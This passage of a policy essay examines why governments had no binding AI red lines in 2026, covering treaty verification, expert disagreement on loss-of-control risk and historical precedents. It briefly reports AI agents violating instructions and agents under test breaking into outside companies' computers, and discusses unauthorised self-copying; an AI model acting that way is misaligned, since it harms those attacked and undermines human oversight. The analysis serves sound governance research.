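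Vagueness therefore seems to have caused a delay that negotiators could have reduced once they had a mandate. But it made refusal easier, because no government had to reject a specific ban in public. A mandate might have been slightly more likely if the Global Call had opened with draft bans on AI systems launching nuclear weapons and copying themselves without authorisation. A ban on models that help with biological weapons would still have needed a threshold that nobody had worked out.

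## Whether compliance could be verified

A government may accept a clearly worded ban and still refuse to sign it because it suspects that others would secretly break it. On this explanation, AI red lines are lacking because the parties could not verify that others were keeping an agreement. This would be true only if states do not sign agreements they cannot verify, and if nobody can verify compliance on AI without learning secrets the other side needs to keep. But states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which they could not verify. The worry about secrets is well founded for limits on training large models but much weaker for most bans on uses.

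### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the job into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- a country's reports about its large computing jobs are accurate
- the models, data and code in those reports obey the rules
- its known data centres do no large jobs that the reports leave out
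- it has no hidden data centres, or scattered chips that add up to one.

A country that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false reports but only 15% of hidden data centres. A determined cheat would hide a data centre and have about a 15% chance of being caught, even if inspectors improved enough to catch 99% of false reports.

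AI is hard to inspect because a model is a file, which anyone who holds it can copy in minutes. The same model might handle insurance claims or help choose military targets, and a data centre looks the same from outside either way. Testing commercial products would miss models that a government keeps for itself. Chips are easier to track because they are expensive physical objects, few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Most proposals therefore involve tracking hardware and trying to infer from it what the software is doing.

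### How much detection is enough

Inspectors need to catch only enough violations that a government would expect to lose by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *d*, its average gain from cheating is 10(1 − *d*) − 30*d*, or 10 − 40*d*. This is negative when *d* exceeds 25%, so above that level the government does better by complying.

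Suppose the most intrusive inspection the government will tolerate has only a 20% chance of detecting a violation. Then no deal is possible, even if both sides want one, because any inspection strict enough to deter cheating is stricter than the government will allow. Small changes to these numbers can make a deal possible.

| Change to the example | Detection needed | Detection available | Deal possible? |
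| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 20% | No |
| Gain from cheating falls to 5 | 14% | 20% | Yes |
| Gain from cheating rises to 30 | 50% | 20% | No |
| Cost of detection rises to 50 | 17% | 20% | Yes |
| Other states ignore half the violations they detect | 50% | 20% | No |
| Spies have a separate 10% chance of detecting cheating | 25% | 28% | Yes |

The gain from cheating depends on what the treaty limits. A secret training run could bring a large advantage if AI is a race that one side will win. Letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would bring a government little or no advantage. If the gain from cheating were 1 instead of 10, a 3% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

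How much a state loses by being caught depends on what other states do when they find a violation. They can impose sanctions, cut off chip exports or drop their own restraint, but all of these hurt them too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Inspections are less of a deterrent to a government that expects such reluctance.

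Inspectors are also more likely to catch a violation that takes longer. If they have a 20% chance of noticing a violation each year, they have a 36% chance of noticing a two-year violation before it is complete. Battleships took years to build, but a frontier training run takes months, so inspectors have far less time to notice it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why even a government that is not cheating may refuse some inspections. In the paper's model, two states can always reach a deal if inspections reveal only whether the inspected state is arming. This is true however strong the temptation to cheat, because sufficiently close monitoring would expose cheating as soon as it began.

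A real inspection to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows the inspectors how to attack the base. Monitoring therefore has to be good enough to deter cheating, which is the 25% in the example, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This second requirement sets a limit such as the 20%. In the basic model, one state can arm and the other monitors it, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can arm.

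Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons and protected him personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

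Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily detect a battleship under construction. They did not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Better-designed inspections can also make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this at home. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, and the American side devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Inspectors of AI models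 would need a similar device that could detect whether a model breaks a rule without copying the model.

Coe and Vaynman say that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The figure reflects the size of the cases, not how much of the arming resulted from the conflict between transparency and security. Relations between Moscow and Washington had improved before the missile treaty, which could explain both the weaker fear of inspectors and the treaty itself. A government that doesn't want an agreement can also demand inspections it expects the other side to refuse.

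### Technology with civilian and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe study which technologies make inspections most difficult. They examined 24 military technologies in 29 episodes, since some technologies changed over time. They classified each by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a technology found everywhere also learns about much else.

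| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: limits with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, and spacecraft since 1970: no new limits |

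Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose too much else. Spacecraft are an example. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would require close inspection. By the 1980s satellites also served conventional military forces and many industries, so inspections would have exposed far more than the banned weapons. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on such a ban, held between 1978 and 1989, failed.

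They expect AI to fall into the same category, because signs of military purpose would lie deep inside the software, and governments would not let others inspect software that runs much of their economy and armed forces. They suggest regulating what states do with such a technology instead of what they possess. This favours bans on particular acts, such as an attack by an autonomous weapon, over bans on what a model can do. With this approach, other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

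Only five of the 29 episodes fall into the dead zone, so the evidence for it is weaker than the total suggests. One of the five is motor vehicles, for which the data set lists no attempt at an agreement. Another is biological technology since 1953, on which states concluded a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe count that case as moderate support because the treaty has no verification, but it still contradicts the idea that no agreement is possible in the dead zone.

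A treaty that banned all training runs above a certain size would also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to decide which runs were military. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about the 1930s, when a ban on all motorised vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. That ban would also have ended the civilian use of cars and lorries, and a cap on AI training would likewise make inspection easier but increase the economic cost.

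Technology can also move out of the dead zone. In 1964, American negotiators wanted to inspect Soviet space rockets as well as missiles, because the two used the same launch sites and boosters, but the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the Americans no longer demanded inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites. Chips that can run existing models but not train new ones could have a similar effect, though developers would first have to design and adopt them.

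### The methods on offer

Researchers, not governments, have produced the most detailed plans for verifying compliance with an AI treaty. The table draws on work by Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). I inferred the last column from what can be observed with each method.

| Method | What it could confirm | How ready it was | What it leaves uncovered |
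| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registration | Who owns large numbers of AI chips and where they are | Reporting and physical counts could begin at once; chips that prove their own location need better security | Everything the chips are used for |
| Data-centre inspection | That declared chips are present and stay there | Possible at once if governments grant access | Most uses of AI, and models already in circulation |
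| Checks on computing workloads | Whether chips are training a model, how large the run is, and how a model scores on agreed tests | Mostly years of research away | Small-scale use, military command systems |
| Intelligence gathering | Possible signs of hidden data centres or secret projects | In use already, but hard to share as proof | Nothing in principle, but with uncertain success |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of almost any rule, including rules on research | Little preparation needed | Violations that need only a few loyal people |

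Registration works best while the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors would record chips as they leave the factory and then make sure that none go missing. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Older chips are harder to register because someone has to find them first. Timing a chip's responses to signals from known servers would show only roughly where it is, so it would expose less than a visit from inspectors. But the chip would have to protect the digital key that identifies it, or its responses could not be trusted.

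Workload checks are meant to establish what chips are being used for, as well as where they are. An inspector could repeat part of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use to see whether the declared jobs account for all of its activity. A less intrusive idea is to limit the rate of data flow between groups of chips, so that it is high enough for answering users' questions but too low for training a large model. Inspectors would then need to see only the hardware, not any code.

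Another approach uses the same principle as the missile sensor. "Confidential computing" is a hardware feature that lets one party run a test on another's model without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Existing versions may not withstand attacks by a determined government. The approach also depends on having a good test, and nobody had agreed on what result should count as a violation in a test for help with biological weapons.

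Insiders can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. The outside world learned about much of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. A secret frontier AI project would need many engineers, any of whom might talk, although a government can select loyal staff and punish those who speak. Baker and colleagues think that checks based on personnel could offer some assurance with little preparation, whereas the technical layers could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

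The methods governments could use immediately would also reveal the most, because they put foreign inspectors inside data centres that hold company secrets and possibly military ones. Dependable methods that would protect those secrets mostly do not exist. Researchers working on verification are trying to raise the 20% in the example without making inspections more intrusive.

All the technical methods also work only for large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues cover activity that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. That suits a cap on training, but a copied model can run on far fewer chips, so these methods would not reliably detect most violations of a ban on self-copying. Monitoring chips might show that a model has stayed within approved hardware, which would help with models that developers keep secure but not with models that anyone can already download.

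Computing records would not show whether countries were complying with many of the red lines on how AI is used. No foreseeable inspection would let a rival examine a country's nuclear command system, but governments need less reassurance about this red line because cheating would gain a country little. Evidence of mass surveillance could come from a country's own residents, through courts and journalists. If one country broke a ban on mass surveillance, the others would be no less safe, so governments would have little reason to insist on inspections before joining.

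### A draft treaty built around verification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, published the fullest attempt to combine these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would govern the coalition through an executive council, and each could carry out its own checks.

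The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using current models, even though training for some of them exceeded the limit. The draft estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

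Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep together more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The limit is so low because a small group of chips can still train a model, only more slowly. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two years.

The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, such as work on better algorithms, or make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to police this restriction. It is the hardest part of the treaty to check, because an algorithm can be a few pages of text, and probably the hardest for scientists to accept.

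The draft says it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. That seems to conflict with Scher and Thiergart's finding that most verification methods need years of work, even though Scher co-wrote both. The draft resolves the conflict by giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips from the start. It explicitly accepts that sensitive information might leak and that the United States would give up its lead.

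Governments would accept those terms only if they shared the institute's fears. A government that believes a secret training run could kill its own citizens has little to gain from cheating, and it will probably accept more intrusive inspections to stop others from cheating. For such a government, both sides of the 25% and 20% comparison improve. The draft concedes that the political will does not yet exist, so it is more useful for showing what a verified treaty might contain than for explaining why governments had none in 2026.

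### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the treaty's three depositary governments (the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain) could each veto any action.

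The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention because it was giving up little. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, after a review found them of limited military use to a country with nuclear weapons. Diseases are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and a nuclear power could deter their use in other ways. A ban might also discourage poorer states from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. American officials thought Moscow would gain no great advantage by cheating, so they did not need a high chance of detecting it.

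The Soviet leadership evidently judged the weapons differently. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it expanded its programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

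The later talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspection visits would miss violations yet put military and commercial secrets at risk. By then, biology had become the kind of technology that Vaynman and Volpe consider hardest to inspect.

A treaty can therefore exist without verification, but the lack of it can have serious consequences. Supporters of AI red lines can cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that a ban without inspectors is possible, and it did make biological weapons illegitimate, but opponents can cite it as proof that a rival will sign and cheat. The convention is a closer precedent for a promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions than for a cap on AI training, because such a promise would also require signatories to give up little.

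### Whether governments raised the objection

When governments refuse a treaty because they cannot verify compliance, they often say so. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban on anti-satellite weapons would be impossible to verify and that the information disclosed in inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

The prominent American and Chinese objections to AI agreements in 2025 and 2026 concerned global governance, the American lead and exclusion, rather than verification. Governments and UN officials who mentioned verification mostly wanted more of it, including the 21 countries in their September call and Türk in his speech.

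Russia came closer to objecting that compliance couldn't be verified in the talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2017 paper, it called the difficulty of separating civilian from military systems an essential obstacle to progress. But it used this point mainly to argue that limits could deprive people of the benefits of civilian technology, and it also said existing law was enough.

The objection therefore seems to come mainly from analysts, including some who want a treaty. This is only moderate evidence that verification mattered little, since officials may have raised the objection privately and delegations rarely argue about inspectors before they have a text. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise puts why adversaries would negotiate at all ahead of how to enforce a deal.

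If the United States and China had decided in 2026 to negotiate a cap on AI training, verification would probably have been the next serious obstacle. Each would have had to let the other's inspectors into its most valuable data centres, or wait years for verification methods that reveal less. They could have spent those years negotiating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over missiles, but their diplomats had no mandate to start.

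## Scientific disagreement about catastrophic risk

Experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI, and a government that doubts AI could cause a catastrophe has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors. This disagreement is at most a partial explanation for the lack of a binding agreement, because states have signed treaties on other dangers while scientists were still arguing about them, and some red lines do not depend on a forecast.

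### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known version of the first step of this argument in 1992. He studied "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whose expertise governments recognise and rely on. Members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want. In his account of the ozone treaty, the network included atmospheric scientists and officials at the UN Environment Programme and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

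Haas thought a small network of experts could influence policy without agreement across their whole field, provided its members agreed with each other and had access to government. He also thought that uncertainty increases experts' influence, because governments that do not understand a problem turn to people who seem to. His theory is therefore more complex than the claim that uncertainty makes governments wait.

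The Beijing statement on red lines came from a group of scientists who share a policy and a view of how AI might escape control. Other AI researchers dispute that view, and there is no agreed test that could settle the matter. Trump's adviser Kratsios dismissed the group's main concern as ideology.

### Two international assessments

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers, and the published list includes China but not the United States.

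The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, described experts as divided over whether humans would lose control of AI in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the likelihood modest but the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted this passage.

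The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that AI agents had already violated instructions. It could not say with confidence how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic, or how well existing rules on AI work.

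Panel members declared broad agreement with the text without having to endorse every point. Agreement was easier because the report does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the panel's mandate does not include prescribing policy. In Haas's terms, the members agreed on some of the causes but had not committed to a shared policy.

A sceptical government could also object to the panel's co-chairs. Maria Ressa announced the Global Call, and Yoshua Bengio signed it and chairs the International AI Safety Report. This objection is weakened because the other 38 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia.

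Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on a risk is clear. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. At the launch of the panel's report, António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

Experiments on loss of control are still a weak basis for a treaty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence and not a probability. It found only two studies on whether AI systems can copy themselves autonomously, and called that evidence "speculative" because their results conflicted. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

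Some of the reviewers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so their caution is more convincing than it would be from sceptics. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and they note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours under realistic conditions.

### What researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent forecasts from a standing panel of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of each other's answers and can revise their own.

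| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 published AI researchers, October 2023 (a subset for each question) | Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Another subset of the same researchers | Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
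| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 19 May to 10 June 2026; number not stated in the summary | Chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same experts | Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
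| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks, with pragmatic mitigations | Above 5% for all 24, above 10% for five |

The two medians from Grace and colleagues are inconsistent. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was higher than the median for extinction from AI by any cause, even though losing control is only one of those causes. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently had a large effect on the answers. The medians are better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large it is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

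The five risks that Saeri and colleagues report above 10% include environmental harm and inequality, so their figures are not estimates of extinction either.

Experts also disagree less than the spread of forecasts suggests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in earlier forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. Governments would still face much of that uncertainty even if the experts agreed.

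### Possibility, likelihood, timing and policy

Hardly anyone disputes that people can use AI to do serious harm. People disagree more about whether an AI system could permanently escape human control, and among those who accept that it could, estimates of the likelihood differ enormously.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which sceptical and worried forecasters examined why they disagreed. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. They looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but one of the most informative was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points. A government that waits for such groups to agree could therefore have to wait until long after 2030.

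Part of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. But for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty in 2026, a danger centuries away is very different from one expected within a decade.

Experts who agree about the danger can still disagree about the burden of proof. When the UN panel's report came out, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations. He treats the lack of a guarantee as a reason to act, whereas sceptics want evidence of danger before governments restrict a useful technology.

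Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who contributed to the International AI Safety Report, argued in a 2024 essay that nobody has a sound method for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. Risk estimates normally rest on a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or on a tested theory, as with asteroid strikes. In their view, AI extinction has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments should restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

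*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued that AI will probably spread through the economy over decades, which leaves time to adapt. It also argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile. It favoured instead strengthening defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics, which would help no matter who builds the AI.

The objection to estimates of catastrophic risk applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, so it does not show that AI is safe. It is most persuasive against expensive restrictions that only a forecast could justify.

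### The Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. The treaty that set those limits is nevertheless the usual example of states acting on scientific advice.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone |
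| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and cooperation without limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest CFC maker, says it would support international limits |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft take measurements inside the ozone hole |
| 16 September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries must halve their CFC use by 1999 |
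| 15 March 1988 | An international panel of scientists concludes that CFCs are the main cause of the hole |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | States agree to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 |

In 1987 some scientists still thought air currents or solar activity might explain the Antarctic ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates left the hole out of the talks for this reason. Forecasts of global ozone loss had also changed repeatedly. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it forecast only 2% to 4%.

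Experts agreed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, so negotiators knew which chemicals to limit. The ozone case shows that a binding agreement doesn't require experts to agree on the size of a danger or prove that the harm has begun. It may still require them to agree on how the harm would come about. AI experts are closer to that kind of agreement on misuse than on loss of control.

Science was only part of the reason DuPont changed its position. In 1986 it expected stricter American rules and preferred a treaty that would bind its foreign competitors too. Limits would also create a market for substitutes. In early March 1988, its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The company made its promise to stop production only after the scientific panel had reported.

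The protocol also let states act before the science was settled, because it required regular reviews of the evidence. Within three years they replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out. An AI treaty could start with a narrow ban and expand in the same way, although that would deter any government that already fears such expansion.

### Strong evidence, weak agreements

Scientific agreement about a danger does not always lead to binding international limits. Scientists have agreed for decades that human activity is warming the planet, but under the 2015 Paris Agreement each country sets its own emissions target and has no legal duty to meet it. Researchers estimate that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, but the UN General Assembly has addressed antibiotic resistance with political declarations, in 2016 and 2024, not a treaty.

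In both cases, effective limits would be costly for many industries or countries, whereas CFCs came from a few companies that could develop substitutes. Scientific agreement probably makes a treaty more likely, but it does not remove the economic and political obstacles.

### Which red lines need a forecast

A government deciding whether to accept a red line will weigh its cost against the danger it reduces. Let *p* be the amount by which a ban lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the yearly cost of the ban. Judged on cost alone, the ban is worthwhile if *p* × *L* > *C*, or

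*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe, *L*, is $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. A ban that costs $0.5 billion a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 200,000. A ban that costs $100 billion a year has to lower it by more than 1 in 1,000. If one expert thinks either ban would lower the chance by 1 in 10,000 and another thinks the reduction would be 100 times larger, both should support the cheaper ban, but only the second should support the expensive one.

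Banning machines from launching nuclear weapons would have few drawbacks, and the case for it does not depend on predicting what AI will become. Warning systems already make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The case also rests on the belief that a person should be responsible for the decision to launch. The case for banning mass surveillance does not depend on predictions either, because governments can already conduct such surveillance and the objection is that it violates people's rights.

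Forbidding AI systems to copy themselves without permission would also impose little burden, so even speculative evidence might be enough to justify it. Scientific disagreement matters more for a ban on models that help with biological weapons, because that ban would impose a greater burden and the UN panel could not say how large the danger is.

Scientific disagreement matters most for a ban on uncontrolled self-improvement, which could stop valuable work if it were strict. The main argument for the ban is the prediction that self-improvement could become too fast for people to control, and experts dispute this prediction. The case for a cap on training depends on similar predictions about more capable models.

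### Whether governments were waiting for the science

The United States voted against the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN set up to assess the evidence. This suggests it was not waiting for scientists to agree. Many of the 117 countries that voted for the panel may have been waiting, but the panel says its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue that May and too late for the campaign's deadline. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so even a unanimous report would not have covered autonomous weapons or nuclear launch.

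Agreement among experts could still have weakened other obstacles. If American and Chinese leaders both believed that whoever built the most advanced AI first would lose control of it, neither would see an advantage in racing. But if experts agreed that AI was controllable and dangerous only in the wrong hands, each government would have a stronger reason to build it before the other.

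## The absence of a catastrophe

One explanation for the lack of AI red lines is that governments usually restrict a dangerous technology only after it has killed people, and AI had caused no catastrophe by December 2026. A disaster may persuade governments that doubt experts' forecasts. The historical record only partly supports this explanation. Some disasters led to treaties within months, but others led to weak agreements, late ones or none, and states banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. There were also serious AI incidents in 2026, when agents under test broke into outside companies' computers, but governments responded mostly with domestic bills, hearings and voluntary pledges.

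### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, but also for a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland calls this too broad in a 2018 paper. His own 1997 definition, which *During Disaster* (2021) cites, covers sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm later. The harm must affect or threaten an identifiable place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because they may not change what governments work on.

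A near miss can therefore be a focusing event, but only if people hear about it. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dealt with in 1983 could not become one at the time because the Soviet authorities kept it secret for years. Mass surveillance does not fit the definition well because its harm builds up gradually.

According to Birkland, an event gives advocates of a policy more effective arguments. To lead to a treaty, it probably also needs visible victims, a clear cause and a remedy already worked out. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, March 2026) adds that governments need an institution through which to act and aligned incentives. It argues that rapid progress on AI may be possible only after a crisis, and that the opportunity closes as attention moves on.

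### Disasters and the treaties that followed

| Event | Main agreement that followed | Interval | What it required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months | Lifeboats for everyone, radio watches, an ice patrol |
| First large poison gas attack, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 10 years | No use of chemical or biological weapons, though states could keep them |
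| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years | No spread of nuclear weapons to further states |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | 9 months | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | Convention on major industrial accidents, June 1993 | 8.5 years | National safety rules for hazardous plants |
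| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two nuclear accident conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Prompt warnings, and a system for requesting and giving help |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action plan, September 2011 | No treaty | Voluntary safety measures |
| WannaCry cyberattack, May 2017 | None | No treaty | – |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | WHO pandemic agreement, May 2025 | 5.3 years | Prevention and sharing of medical products; an annex is unfinished |

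The sinking of the *Titanic* had all three features. About 1,500 people died, and the ship had lifeboat space for only about half the people on board, which British rules allowed. Shipping nations could agree on more lifeboats because no country gained from having too few. But the First World War kept the convention from taking effect as planned, and states wrote a new one in 1929.

The Cuban missile crisis had almost no victims, but it frightened the two leaders whose consent mattered most. A draft treaty was also ready, because the United States and Britain had proposed a partial test ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The draft allowed underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections that had blocked a full ban. The resulting treaty did not limit missiles, and the crisis was not the only reason for it, because concern about radioactive fallout had been growing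 since the 1950s.

Less than a month after Chernobyl, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency ordered the drafting of the two conventions. The agency had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and giving assistance, and experts turned them into treaties over the summer. But the conventions did not restrict how anyone built or ran a reactor. A treaty on the safety of nuclear plants took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

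Two of the three fast cases produced safety standards and duties to warn or help, and only the test ban was a flat prohibition. If governments responded to an AI catastrophe as they did to Chernobyl, they would probably first agree on a duty to report accidents, which would be useful but would not be a red line.

Hiroshima is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that a catastrophe brings agreement. The victims were visible and the cause was certain, and in 1946, less than a year after the attack, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Rivalry with the Soviet Union blocked the plan, because the Soviets would not accept inspections and a halt to their own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

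Thousands of people died in Bhopal, India, after gas leaked from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of an American company. The treaty that eventually followed has only about 20 members. AI could cause a similar disaster, with the victims in one country and the developer in another.

These events were picked because they are well known and often cited, so they can't show how often disasters lead to treaties. But the fast cases appear to have had something in common besides the disaster: an existing proposal that required the main powers to give up little.

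### A ban that came first

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such weapons widely, and no disaster had prompted the ban. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors and weapons experts to study what the lasers would do to soldiers.

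The United States had been developing blinding lasers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995. The American government dropped its opposition to a ban weeks before the final talks. It could accept one because the protocol lets armies use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and does not cover accidental blinding. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol.

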